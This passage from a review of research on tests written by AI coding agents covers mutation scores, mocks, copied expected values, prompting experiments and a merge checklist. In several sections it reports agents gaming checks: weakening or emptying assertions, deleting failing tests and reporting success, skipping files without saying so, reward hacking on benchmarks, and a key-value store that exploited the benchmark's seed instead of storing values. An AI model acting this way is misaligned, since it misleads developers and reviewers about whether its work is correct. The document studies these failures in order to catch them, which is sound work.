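| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% |

Pasternak's experiment also included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose tests killed 82% and 72% of the mutants. The missing code doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lower scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1% when it could also run the correct program.

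Egashira and colleagues used mutants that were harder to catch than those of Pasternak and colleagues, who made simple changes anywhere in the code. Such changes can disturb many results at once. Egashira and colleagues refined their mutants so that as few tests as possible would catch them. For 73% of these mutants, only one test in the reference suite did, so an agent had to check almost exactly the right behaviour.

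Two of the mutants survived because of familiar testing mistakes. One made the search tool ast-grep ignore every file but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file, so its fixture couldn't reveal the fault. The other produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Claude Opus 5 requested a script for the right shell but checked only that the result was long and mentioned certain commands, which was also true of the wrong script.

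These results show that a suite can look thorough and still miss many requirements, but they don't show that people would do better. The reference suites kill every mutant because the researchers kept only mutants that those suites catch. An AI agent also wrote the reference suites, so the benchmark contains no human score. Its tests check only a program's input and output, so they don't need mocks.

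AI-written tests can look much better than human ones when the model has more information. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write tests for 29 real Python bugs. These tests detected 69% of the bugs, compared with 17.2% for the projects' existing tests. But according to Leith's summary, the model had received both the bug report and the fix. The people who wrote the existing tests didn't know the bugs existed. The comparison suggests that a model can write a useful regression test once someone has found a bug, but not that it would have found the bug itself.

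### Assertions, coverage and smells in pull requests

Studies of pull requests cover many more projects than the experiments do, but most of them measure features of the test code instead of the faults it catches. One such feature is test smells, patterns that make a test hard to understand or change but don't necessarily stop it from detecting faults well. An example is a long series of assertions that doesn't make clear which one failed.

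*Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,582 pull requests involving agents with 3,122 human ones in four languages. Differences in some smells were statistically significant but negligible in size. This study combined projects in a way that can distort results, so the team later made a larger comparison within projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects from January 2025 to April 2026.

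Across all projects combined, about 60% of pull requests changed tests, whether or not an agent took part. Within the same project, and for changes of equal size, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. If 60% of a project's human pull requests change tests, about 71% of its agent pull requests would. This difference doesn't appear in the combined figures because projects vary in how much they use agents.

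The agents' pull requests added tests more often than human ones but were less likely to modify or delete existing tests. This could leave more outdated fixtures behind, although the researchers didn't measure that. New tests in the agents' pull requests were also more likely to contain an oracle (odds ratio 1.71), which means they check something, though the check may be weak. The evidence on test smells was borderline, and the differences disappeared when the researchers compared individual test methods.

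In the 95 projects they could build, the researchers found no difference between agents' tests and human tests in how well they covered the production code that a pull request changed. When a pull request changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they used, but that result comes from only 11 projects.

Other coverage studies also give mixed results. Milanese and colleagues cite one by Alves and Teixeira, in which AI-only pull requests had higher test coverage of their changed code than human ones and assertions of similar quality. They also cite Dipongkor and colleagues, who studied only agents' pull requests. When those pull requests changed both code and tests, the new tests raised coverage of the added lines in only 35.9% of cases in Java and 22.5% in Python. Existing tests already covered some of those lines.

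In *Testing with AI Agents* (2026), Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues compared test methods in TypeScript projects. The median AI-written test had 12 lines and two assertions, and the median human test had 11 lines and one. They could measure coverage in only three projects, with 59 AI commits. The average changes in coverage were all below a quarter of a percentage point for both groups, too small to support much of a conclusion about either.

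Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared the assertions in 179,732 Python test files from agents' pull requests with those in 24,941 from human ones. They acknowledge that the comparison is invalid because their program couldn't interpret the plain `assert` statements that pytest uses. The program classified assertions as strong if they checked something specific, such as an exact value, and it rated about 85% of the agents' assertions and 88% of the human ones as strong.

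Agents' test files contained typical edge cases more often than human test files did. For example, 27.7% of agents' files passed a zero to a function, compared with 11.2% of human files. The program that counted these cases recognised only values written directly in the call, so a zero stored in a variable didn't count.

The agents' files also contained more signs of possible flakiness, such as random numbers, fixed waiting times and file access, with an average of 0.41 to 0.46 per file against 0.30 in the human files. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run suspicious tests 100 times each but don't report how many were flaky. Opening a file is weak evidence of flakiness, because a test that reads a real temporary file may be stable. Such a test also checks more than a test that replaces the file with a mock.

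### Why the results can all be right

An agent can use mocks in a larger share of its tests than a programmer does and still write a stronger suite. Suppose a programmer writes 10 tests for a module, 2 of them with mocks, and an agent writes 30, 9 of them with mocks. The agent uses mocks in 30% of its tests and the programmer in 20%, but the agent has also written 21 tests without mocks, compared with the programmer's 8. If those 21 tests check different behaviour from one another, the agent's suite will probably kill more mutants.

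The studies also tested different models on different tasks:

| Study | Agents or models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | Mainly Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, commits from 2025 | Other commits in the same projects |
| Leith | Claude models from version 4.6, plus older ones in Quay | Human tests in Django and pandas |
| Pasternak and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 | The same projects' original tests |
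| Egashira and colleagues | Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | AI-written reference tests |
| Milanese and colleagues, larger study | Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin, January 2025 to April 2026 | Human pull requests in the same projects |

The figures on mocks are the most likely to be out of date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, after the last commit that Hora and Robbes examined. In Quay, tests by these newer models had far fewer critical defects than tests by earlier models. Agents may therefore use mocks differently now, but none of the newer studies repeated Hora and Robbes's count.

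Commit histories also don't reliably show whether a human or an AI wrote a test. A programmer can paste in code from a chatbot without leaving a trace, or rewrite an agent's test before committing it. Both practices make human and AI tests look more alike. The experiments avoid this problem, but they leave out the reviewers who might reject or improve a weak test.

None of the studies measured whether agents' mocks and fixtures hide more faults than human-written ones. Leith came closest by grading test setups, but graded each test separately. Whether a shortcut in one test hides a fault depends on the rest of the suite, so these grades can't show which hide more.

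To compare the two directly, researchers would give people and agents the same module, time and instructions, with a real database and mail client available. They would then put faults into the code that each suite's fixtures and test doubles replace, and count how many each suite catches. None of these studies tracked which bugs in the finished programs reached users, so researchers could do that too.

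## How AI coding agents come to write tests that check too little

Coding agents may write weak tests for several reasons. An agent may copy the code's mistakes into the expected values, stop as soon as all the tests pass, or remove checks that block its progress. Its training may have rewarded passing tests, and it may be unable to reach the services that a realistic test needs. Researchers have thoroughly tested the explanation that agents copy the code's mistakes, but have hardly tested the one about unreachable services.

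### Expected values copied from the code

An agent that writes tests for finished code has to get the expected values from somewhere. If it works them out by reading the code, the code becomes its own oracle. Suppose a programmer had already removed `.lower()` from `save()` when an agent wrote this test:

```python
def test_save_stores_address():
    User("Ada@Example.com").save()
    assert db.find("Ada@Example.com") is not None
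```

The test runs the faulty line with an address that exposes the fault and checks the database, but it still passes because its expected row is wrong.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure systematically how faulty code affects the tests that language models write from it. They asked 11 models to write tests from either the faulty or the corrected version of the same code. Tests based on the corrected code detected an average of 13.5% of 41 real bugs, while tests based on the faulty code detected 7.1%. But a model that sees the corrected code has in effect seen the answer, so this comparison doesn't show what a model would do without any code to copy.

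Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, added that condition:

1. Five models wrote ten solutions to each of a large set of short Python exercises.
2. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong results, choosing the one for each exercise that the fewest reference tests caught.
3. The models wrote tests from the description of the exercise, from the faulty code, or from both. In a further condition, they wrote tests in a conversation that already contained the faulty code as their own earlier answer.
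4. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. Once a model had the code, adding the description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points. Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests didn't eliminate the difference.

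Neither the number of tests nor their line coverage explains the result. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its own tests, it wrote 7,789 of them, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults. Line coverage was similar. Tests based on the description were often less likely than the others to trigger the faults, but they detected more of them. The other tests apparently triggered the wrong output and then asserted that it was correct, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the assertions directly.

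The exercises were short, most of the models were small, and every solution was faulty. The figures therefore don't show how often copying causes harm in ordinary work, where much of the code is correct.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, moved the question to large projects. They put faults into the code of 145 real pull requests, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for each change without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran every test on both versions:

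| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that asserted the faulty behavior were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should.

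Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through the projects' later pull requests and found that 83% to 91% still accepted the same fault in the code at the end. A developer who corrects the code then sees a failing test and has to work out whether the test or the code is wrong.

Test-generation tools often make this worse by keeping only tests that pass on the current code. They would have discarded every test in the table's second row, the only ones that exposed the fault. The practice is older than AI models. EvoSuite, a conventional test generator for Java, also records what the code does now and asserts that it stays the same. Such tests are useful for code that already works, but they can't show that new code is right.

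Copied expected values are the best-supported of the five causes because the three studies used different code and models and found an effect in the same direction. The main doubt is whether the newest models copy as much, since two of the studies relied largely on small models and the third dates from 2024.

### Stopping when the tests pass

A coding agent typically writes tests, runs them, fixes those that fail and stops when they all pass, even if the tests never ran some of the code.

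Pasternak and colleagues looked for this pattern in the records of 675 runs, three on each of 225 projects. In every run, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new test suite. The researchers examined the agent's reasoning and the commands it ran:

| What the record shows | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped relevant code or left out a known testing objective | 103 | 15.3% |
| The agent kept a faulty oracle | 75 | 11.1% |
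| Nothing attempted to measure coverage | 376 | 55.7% |

In the first group, the agent did not read source files that affected the behaviour it was testing, or it identified a behaviour but decided not to test it. The faulty oracles included outputs the agent had recognised as wrong, accidental results of malformed input, and assertions the agent had loosened until they no longer checked the intended property.

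The largest figure is the weakest evidence of a defect, because a suite can cover all the code even if no one measures its coverage. But it fits the idea that agents stop once the tests pass, since in these runs they repeatedly ran tests and made repairs without checking what remained untested. On 41 projects, a prompt that warned the agent about all three problems improved most measures, so these habits probably affect the result.

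In the main experiment, Codex worked for an average of two minutes per project and Claude Code for 20. Codex's suites had the lowest mutation score of the three agents, but also the smallest share of vacuous tests. Stopping early seems to leave code untested more than it produces vacuous tests. But the agents ran different models, so the difference may not be due to time.

Pull requests offer indirect support. Agents' new tests often add no coverage of the lines the agents changed. This would be harmless if older tests already ran those lines, but they missed many of them. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and they ran none in nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests.

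Agents also skip material in other kinds of work. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. When agents skipped files without telling the user, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. These were reviews, not test suites, but they suggest an agent's summary is poor evidence of what it examined.

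The evidence for this cause is moderate. The detailed records come from one model in one tool, and Pasternak and colleagues don't know whether other agents fail in the same ways.

### Weakening or emptying tests

An agent can also make a failing test pass by removing whatever fails. In *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026) observed this when four models from 2025 wrote C++ tests for two databases. One was SAP HANA, a commercial product whose source code is secret, so the models can't have been trained on it. The other was LevelDB, a small open-source program that was almost certainly in their training data.

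When a test didn't compile, the researchers sent the compiler's error messages back to the model, up to ten times. This doubled or tripled the share of tests that compiled, to as much as 99% for GPT-5 on SAP HANA. But some of the repairs emptied the test's body or commented out its assertions. An empty test always compiles, and nothing in the procedure would have rejected one.

The models' mutation scores were much higher on LevelDB than on SAP HANA. On SAP HANA, the best model-generated suite killed 25.1% of the mutants, compared with 30.4% for a deliberately reduced set of human tests. On LevelDB, the models scored between 98% and 100%, while the full human suite scored 52.8%. Bekmyradov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to memorization and show a generated LevelDB test that closely resembles the original.

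Other factors could explain part of the gap. The SAP HANA component had more than three times as much code as LevelDB. Missing information also mattered, since GPT-5's score on SAP HANA rose from 10.3% to 25.1% when it also received the files that the code depends on. The perfect scores need caution too, because one model scored 100% on LevelDB with tests that ran only 63% of the lines. The score presumably ignores mutants in code that no test reached.

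The researchers didn't count the emptied tests, so the study shows that weakening happens but not how often or how much it lowered the scores. It also used a fixed repair procedure instead of a full coding agent, which could have read more of the project before giving up on an assertion.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent converting a set of integration tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported the set as converted. The 2% covers every kind of exaggerated success, so the rate for tests alone can be no higher.

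In the merged Java pull requests that Milanese and colleagues compared, the odds of test deletion were only 0.51 to 0.77 times as high when an agent took part as in human pull requests. If agents routinely removed inconvenient tests, those odds would probably be higher. Reviewers may have rejected the worst cases before merging, and an agent can weaken an assertion without deleting the test. Still, agents seem to weaken tests only occasionally in merged work.

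### Training that rewards passing tests

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the score often depends on whether a test suite passes. A model may then learn to make the tests pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

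This argument explains weak tests only if models satisfy tests without doing the task, learned to do so in training, and carry the habit over to tests they write themselves. There is less evidence for each of these claims than for the one before it.

Several evaluations support the claim that models satisfy tests without doing the task. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a specification and a set of visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together. The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap was larger for smaller models and grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

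Honest mistakes probably account for part of that gap, since larger programs are harder to get right. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, passing visible tests but failing hidden ones doesn't by itself show that a solution is reward hacking. Someone has to check how the solution passed the visible tests.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, examined agents' actions in an environment designed so that the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model tried to find an existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer was within reach. That is plausible, but Gui studied the models after training, so the experiment can't show where the behaviour came from.

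The behaviour is more common in some models than in others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. A developer's choices therefore seem to matter a great deal, and a reviewer shouldn't apply one model's rate to another.

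None of these evaluations examined tests the models had written. A model that games somebody else's tests may also write lenient tests for its own code, but this is a guess. The training explanation is well supported for production code, but researchers have largely not checked whether it holds for test suites.

### A key-value store that recomputed its values

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when AI agents kept improving programs against the same tests. The agents built key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. They measured each version with a standard benchmark and tried to make the next one faster.

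After about 12 rounds without progress, the key-value store became roughly six times as fast. The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent's new version exploited this by saving only 16 bytes per key and recalculating the value on each read. The recalculated values always matched the originals, so the correctness tests passed. A human reviewer found the trick only because the improvement looked too good.

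Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells the story from a talk by Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the project. In that version, the agent "had stopped storing data". It still stored the seeds, but not the values. A customer would still lose data, because photographs and invoices can't be recalculated from a seed.

A correct store and a useless one gave the same answers on the benchmark's data. Tests that use a cache with one image or a database with one customer have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues recommend using values with hidden random content and adding tests that restart the store or put it under memory pressure.

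Stoica and others later used the case to separate two causes of misleading passes. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, define them as follows:

- **Requirement gap:** the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious.
- **Model gap:** the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. The benchmark's values were predictable, but real ones aren't. "Model" here means a picture of the environment, not an AI model.

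The two gaps need separate fixes, because unpredictable test values wouldn't add the missing requirement, and writing down the requirement wouldn't make the test values realistic. Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, in which the requirement exists and the assumed conditions are right, but the tests don't enforce the requirement.

The account code can have all three gaps. There is a requirement gap if nobody wrote that users may log in with any capitalisation. There is a model gap if the fake database converts every address to lower case. There is an evaluation gap if the requirement exists and the database is realistic, but no test registers an address with capitals. Many faults hidden by mocks fall under the model gap. One of the paper's examples is a stand-in for a web service that leaves out the real service's request limit.

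The case shows that this can happen, but not how often. The agents had one measurable goal and many attempts to reach it, which put them under more pressure than an agent asked to add tests to a finished module.

### Services the agent cannot reach

Many coding agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that often has no internet connection and no running database. A test that needs a real mail server fails there, but passes if a mock replaces the server. This could help explain why agents' test commits add mocks more often than other commits do.

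Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly. The closest evidence is in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which studied agents that install and set up existing software. When a required component was missing, some agents created a replacement, and the tests passed only because of it. Telling the agents not to do this reduced the problem but didn't prevent it. However, the agents were replacing missing software components, not writing mocks for a test suite.

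A simple experiment could test whether agents use mocks mainly because their sandbox keeps them from reaching a real database. The same agent would write tests for the same module twice, once with a test database it could reach and once without. If it used as many mocks both times, the sandbox wouldn't be the main reason. The agent might instead be imitating the human-written tests in its training data, since people also mock databases and web services more readily than other components.

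### Telling mistakes from gaming

A missing assertion looks the same whether the agent overlooked it or removed it to get a pass. Calling it "hacking" doesn't settle which happened, because reward hacking requires neither deception nor an intention to evade the tests, as Krentsel and colleagues point out. Their example is a cleaning robot that earns points for collecting dust, so it tips dirt on the floor to sweep it up again.

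The record of a run is better evidence of why an agent wrote a faulty test than the test itself. If the agent identifies an output as wrong in its reasoning and then writes a test that expects that output, it didn't do so out of ignorance. Pasternak and colleagues found such cases among the faulty oracles, but the 11.1% also includes other failures, so it isn't a rate of deliberate gaming. Zhang describes agents that disabled tests without telling the user, after writing in their reasoning that they shouldn't. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its decision.

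People have the same habits, and most have a harmless form as well as a dishonest one:

| Habit | As a mistake | As gaming | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying expected values | The agent assumes that the code is right | The agent recognises the output as wrong but expects it anyway | Running a function and pasting its output into the assertion |
| Stopping at a pass | The agent doesn't notice the untested code | The agent knows about it and reports complete tests | Ending the work once the build is green |
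| Weakening a test | The agent wrongly considers a check outdated | The agent deletes a failing check and reports success | Disabling a failing test before a deadline |
| Mocking a service | The agent misunderstands how the service behaves | The agent replaces the service because the real one exposes a fault | Mocking a database because it is awkward to set up |

People usually apply knowledge that isn't in the specification. A database engineer would reject a data store that doesn't keep the values written to it, even if it did well on the benchmark. An agent may lack such knowledge or fail to apply it. It can also try many more versions against the same tests in an afternoon than a person could.

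## Instructing AI coding agents and deciding whether to accept their tests

Suppose the website's owner asks a coding agent to let users change their e-mail address. The ticket, the written request for the change, has three requirements:

- The user can log in with the new address in any capitalisation.
- The old address stops working.
- The program rejects an address that belongs to another account.

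The team can influence the agent's tests by instructing the agent, organising the work, and reviewing the change before merging it. Instructions take the least effort, but agents don't always follow them.

### What to put in an instruction file

An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, is a text in the repository that the agent reads before it starts. In October 2025, Hora and Robbes searched GitHub for such files and counted those that contain the words "test" and "mock":

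| File | Files found | Mention tests | Mention mocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | 112,000 | 102,000 (91%) | 13,000 (12%) |
| copilot-instructions.md | 44,000 | 27,000 (61%) | 7,000 (16%) |
| CURSOR.md | 4,800 | 1,300 (27%) | 200 (4%) |

The middle figures probably flatter these files, since a mention may be no more than the command that runs the tests.

Browser-use, a library that lets AI models operate a web browser, has one of the strictest rules: "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" The only exception is the language model. Hora and Robbes found five commits in which agents had added mocks to this project. Three involved the language model, but the other two seemed to break the rule. They don't say whether the rule was already in the file when those two commits were made, or how often agents added mocks before the rule was added, so the case shows at most that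 a ban can fail.

Agents may also add many mocks because they were instructed to. Home Assistant, a home-automation program, has instructions for agents to mock external services and use realistic data. Agents added mocks in 61 of their 87 test commits to that project.

A file for the account project could look like this:

```
# Tests
- Run `docker compose up -d` first. It starts the test database
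  and mail server.
- Use the real database. For mail, use FakeMailer.
- Create users with registered_user(), not db.insert().
- Take expected values from the ticket. If the code disagrees,
  report it.
- Don't edit or skip existing tests. If one seems wrong, report it.
- Finish with ./ci.sh and paste the summary line it prints.
```

The first three lines give the agent a practical alternative to each shortcut. A ban on mocks is of little use if the agent can't start the database.

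The two lines about reporting matter because an agent may otherwise have no permitted way to deal with a bug. In one run recorded by Pasternak and colleagues, the agent noticed that a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². It had been told to leave the production code alone and stop once the whole suite passed. It wrote a test that expects an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, twice the correct value.

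### Experiments with testing prompts

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), software engineer Dan Luu tested whether short instructions about testing lead to better programs. Luu had Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstandard, a data-compression format, in Rust, using 26 versions of the prompt. One version had no instructions about testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as "Use test-driven development". Four more versions gave the agent a "skill", a longer set of instructions that it can open when needed.

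Each version ran 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a very high effort setting. Luu scored each version by the share of programs that passed all of a set of hidden tests. These tests check cases that a programmer can easily derive from the format's specification. The score measures the programs, not the agents' tests, but Luu also examined what the agents had tested.

No version of the prompt did far better than the rest, and the one without testing instructions scored well above average. Agents mostly wrote their usual unit tests whatever the prompt asked for. Agents told to use mutation testing rarely did. Those told to use fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs, mostly sent data that the program rejected at once. Only 10 of 160 runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, and half of those runs found real bugs.

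Prompting agents to use Rust's built-in test framework doubled the number of tests at medium effort but didn't make the programs more correct. Many tests used data that couldn't expose a likely mistake. For a feature that splits data into four streams, for example, some tests used four identical streams, so a program that mixed up their order still passed.

A skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored best. It tells the agent to list likely mistakes before writing the code, and to choose test data for which an incorrect program would give a different result from a correct one. Even so, one agent identified reversed bit order as a risk and then tested for it with a sequence that reads the same in both directions.

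Luu had predicted that test-driven development would do worse than average (55% confidence), that tools for mathematical proof would not do better (52%), and that "Make no mistakes" would not beat having no instructions (95%). Three other predictions were that popular skills wouldn't help. Luu judged all six correct, but admits to having expected the two-minute skill to do badly. Luu also warns against relying on the order of the versions, because the differences between them were small. A second task, the mail protocol IMAP, gave similar results with 40 runs per version, but both tasks involve writing a new program from a detailed specification. An agent that adds a function to an old website may respond differently.

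Pasternak and colleagues measured the tests themselves. After finding the three bad habits in their records of Codex, they wrote a prompt against them with four steps:

1. List all production files and public functions before choosing what to test.
2. Build inputs that reach the intended code, and repair a difficult setup instead of testing something easier.
3. Work out expected results from a stated requirement or an independent calculation, never just from the program's output.
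4. When the suite passes, measure coverage and add tests for important code that it misses.

They tried it on 41 projects:

| Average per project | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 92.2% | 96.4% |
| Mutation score | 70.0% | 73.6% |
| Overlap between tests | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| Vacuous-test rate | 3.9% | 3.6% |

With 120 mutants, the new prompt would catch about four more than the old one. The comparison is between one run with the new prompt and the average of three runs with the old one, and it has no margin of error, so the smaller differences could be chance. It also can't show which of the four steps helped.

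Both experiments favour instructions that describe a specific action over those that name a technique. Neither found a prompt that made review unnecessary.

### Writing a failing test first

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a test, watches it fail, and writes just enough code to make it pass. Willison (2026) recommends the prompt "Use red/green TDD" as a short way to get better results from coding agents, but the measurements so far don't support this. In Luu's experiment, the TDD prompt doubled the number of tests, but the programs were correct less often than average.

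*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, describes a smaller experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to three tasks with and without TDD, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them without knowing which were which. A solution written without TDD came first in four of five rounds, although three of those rounds reused the same two non-TDD solutions. On the medium-sized task, mutation scores were 84% and 90% without TDD and ranged from 77% to 90% with it. TDD used 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The cost probably rose by less than that, because many of the tokens were stored text that the model read again.

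The article also questions what a failing test proves when the same agent writes it, runs it and reports the failure. Some agents skipped the failing run or wrote the code before it, so the test passed the first time. A failure is useful evidence only if someone checks its cause.

For a bug fix, a reviewer can easily check that the test fails without the fix by reverting the fix and running the test. This works whether the agent wrote the test or the fix first, so a team has good reason to require such a test from an agent and little reason to require test-driven development.

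### Having someone else write the tests

If one agent writes the code and another writes the tests, the second may avoid the first one's mistakes. The best evidence is indirect. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models caught more faults when they wrote tests from the description alone than when the faulty code was already in the conversation. Because the advantage came from keeping the code out of the conversation, a second agent that starts by reading the finished code would probably lose it.

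Luu's results also suggest that a second attempt may not be independent of the first. When told to compare two implementations, agents tended to write the same thing twice, including the same bug. In another version of the prompt, agents had to audit their finished code. The 42 runs that used a separate agent for the audit scored worse than the other audit runs, perhaps because agents asked for help when they were already struggling.

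For the change of address, the team could have a second agent write the tests from the ticket and the line `change_email(old, new)`, without seeing the function's body. A person could also write the tests, or read the agent's failing test before the agent writes any code. *TDD inside the agent loop* describes both arrangements but doesn't measure them. They take up someone's time, so they make most sense where a mistake would be serious, as with logins and payments.

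### Protecting existing tests

An agent that is allowed to edit existing tests can make a failure disappear by rewriting the test that caught it. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, counted seven times in a single build that an agent declared a test wrong and rewrote it. At least one of those tests did need replacing, because it was supposed to recreate a timing problem between two processes and never did. The case therefore supports checking such edits rather than banning them.

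This is one developer's experience, and it concerns tests the agent had generated itself. Milanese and colleagues found that, in merged pull requests, agents delete tests less often than people do. But protecting existing tests takes very little effort. A repository can require a person to approve every change to existing test files, and an agent that needs to change one can explain why.

Putting tests in a separate package may help too. Luu reports that the programmer Jamie Brandon couldn't get agents to write the kind of test he asked for on one project. He succeeded on another after moving the tests into their own package and telling the agents to keep them there and leave the program's public interface unchanged.

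### Proof that the tests ran

Most teams use a continuous integration (CI) server, which runs a fixed set of checks on every proposed change. An agent's own test run may differ from these checks. In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (2026), Dan Holloran describes five months of work with a group of coding agents. Some reported passing tests just before CI rejected their changes, and one reported that it had read only the end of the test output.

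More often, the agents did run checks, but the wrong ones. They skipped type checking, a quality check that only CI performs, or the production build. In one case, all 3,933 tests passed on the agent's machine but one failed in CI, which used a newer version of the JavaScript runtime Node. The newer version was fast enough to read a cookie in the same millisecond it expired.

Holloran now makes agents run exactly the commands that CI runs and paste the test runner's summary line, such as `Tests 3933 passed (3933)`. An agent could invent this line, so it has to be checked against the CI log, which takes about five seconds. The log can also go out of date. One change passed at 3:13 and failed at 3:20 without any edits, because someone had published a security warning about a package in between. CI should therefore be checked again just before the merge.

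### A checklist before merging

The times below are rough estimates for a change of about 50 lines. The cheapest checks come first.

| Step | Time | Block the merge if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the agent's summary line with the CI log and with the last run on the main code | Under a minute | The numbers don't match, or more tests are skipped than before |
| 2. Read all changes to existing tests, fixtures and test settings | 2 minutes | A check has disappeared and the ticket doesn't explain why |
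| 3. List what the new tests mock or seed | 5 minutes | No test runs the real code behind it and checks the result |
| 4. Compare the expected values with the ticket | 5 minutes | A value contradicts the ticket or comes only from the program's output |
| 5. Stub each changed function or, for a bug fix, restore the old code | 1 minute each | All tests still pass |
| 6. Mutate the changed lines | A few minutes, mostly computer time | A surviving mutant would cause a fault that users notice |

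The last step takes longer with a slower suite. The human-written suites that Pasternak and colleagues studied took an average of 7 seconds to run, so running one against ten mutants would take just over a minute.

### The agent's change of address

The agent submits this function and test, and reports that all tests pass. `db.update()` replaces the address in an existing row.

```python
def change_email(old, new):
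    if db.find(new):
        raise DuplicateEmail(new)
    db.update(old.lower(), new)

def test_user_can_change_email():
    with patch("accounts.db") as mock_db:
        mock_db.find.return_value = None
        change_email("ada@example.com", "Ada@New.example")
    mock_db.update.assert_called_once_with(
        "ada@example.com", "Ada@New.example")
```

**Step 1** reveals a problem. The summary line is `4 passed, 1 skipped`, and CI gives the same numbers, but the last run on the main code had no skipped tests.

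The agent couldn't start the mail server in its sandbox, so it marked the end-to-end test of a new user's journey as skipped. CI can start the server, so the reviewer removes the skip marker.

**Step 3** blocks the merge because the new test replaces the whole database, despite the instruction file, and no other test runs `change_email()`.

**Step 4** reveals the bug. The test expects the database to receive `Ada@New.example`, with capitals, because the agent copied that value from its own code. The ticket requires that Ada can log in with her new address, but she couldn't, because `login()` searches in lower case.

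**Step 5** finds nothing. If the reviewer empties the function, the mock receives no call and the test fails.

**Step 6** finds three surviving mutants. The test still passes if the reviewer removes `.lower()`, changes the condition to `False`, or deletes the line that raises the error. None of these mutants reveals the real bug, which is that the code doesn't convert `new`.

The reviewer asks for tests that use the real database:

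```python
def test_user_can_change_email():
    register({"email": "Ada@Example.com"}, FakeMailer())
    change_email("ADA@example.com", "Ada@New.example")
    assert login("ada@NEW.example") is not None
    assert login("ada@example.com") is None

def test_cannot_take_another_users_email():
    register({"email": "ada@example.com"}, FakeMailer())
    register({"email": "bob@example.com"}, FakeMailer())
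    with pytest.raises(DuplicateEmail):
        change_email("ada@example.com", "BOB@example.com")
```

Both tests fail on the agent's code. They pass once the agent adds `new = new.lower()` as the function's first line, and they kill the three surviving mutants.
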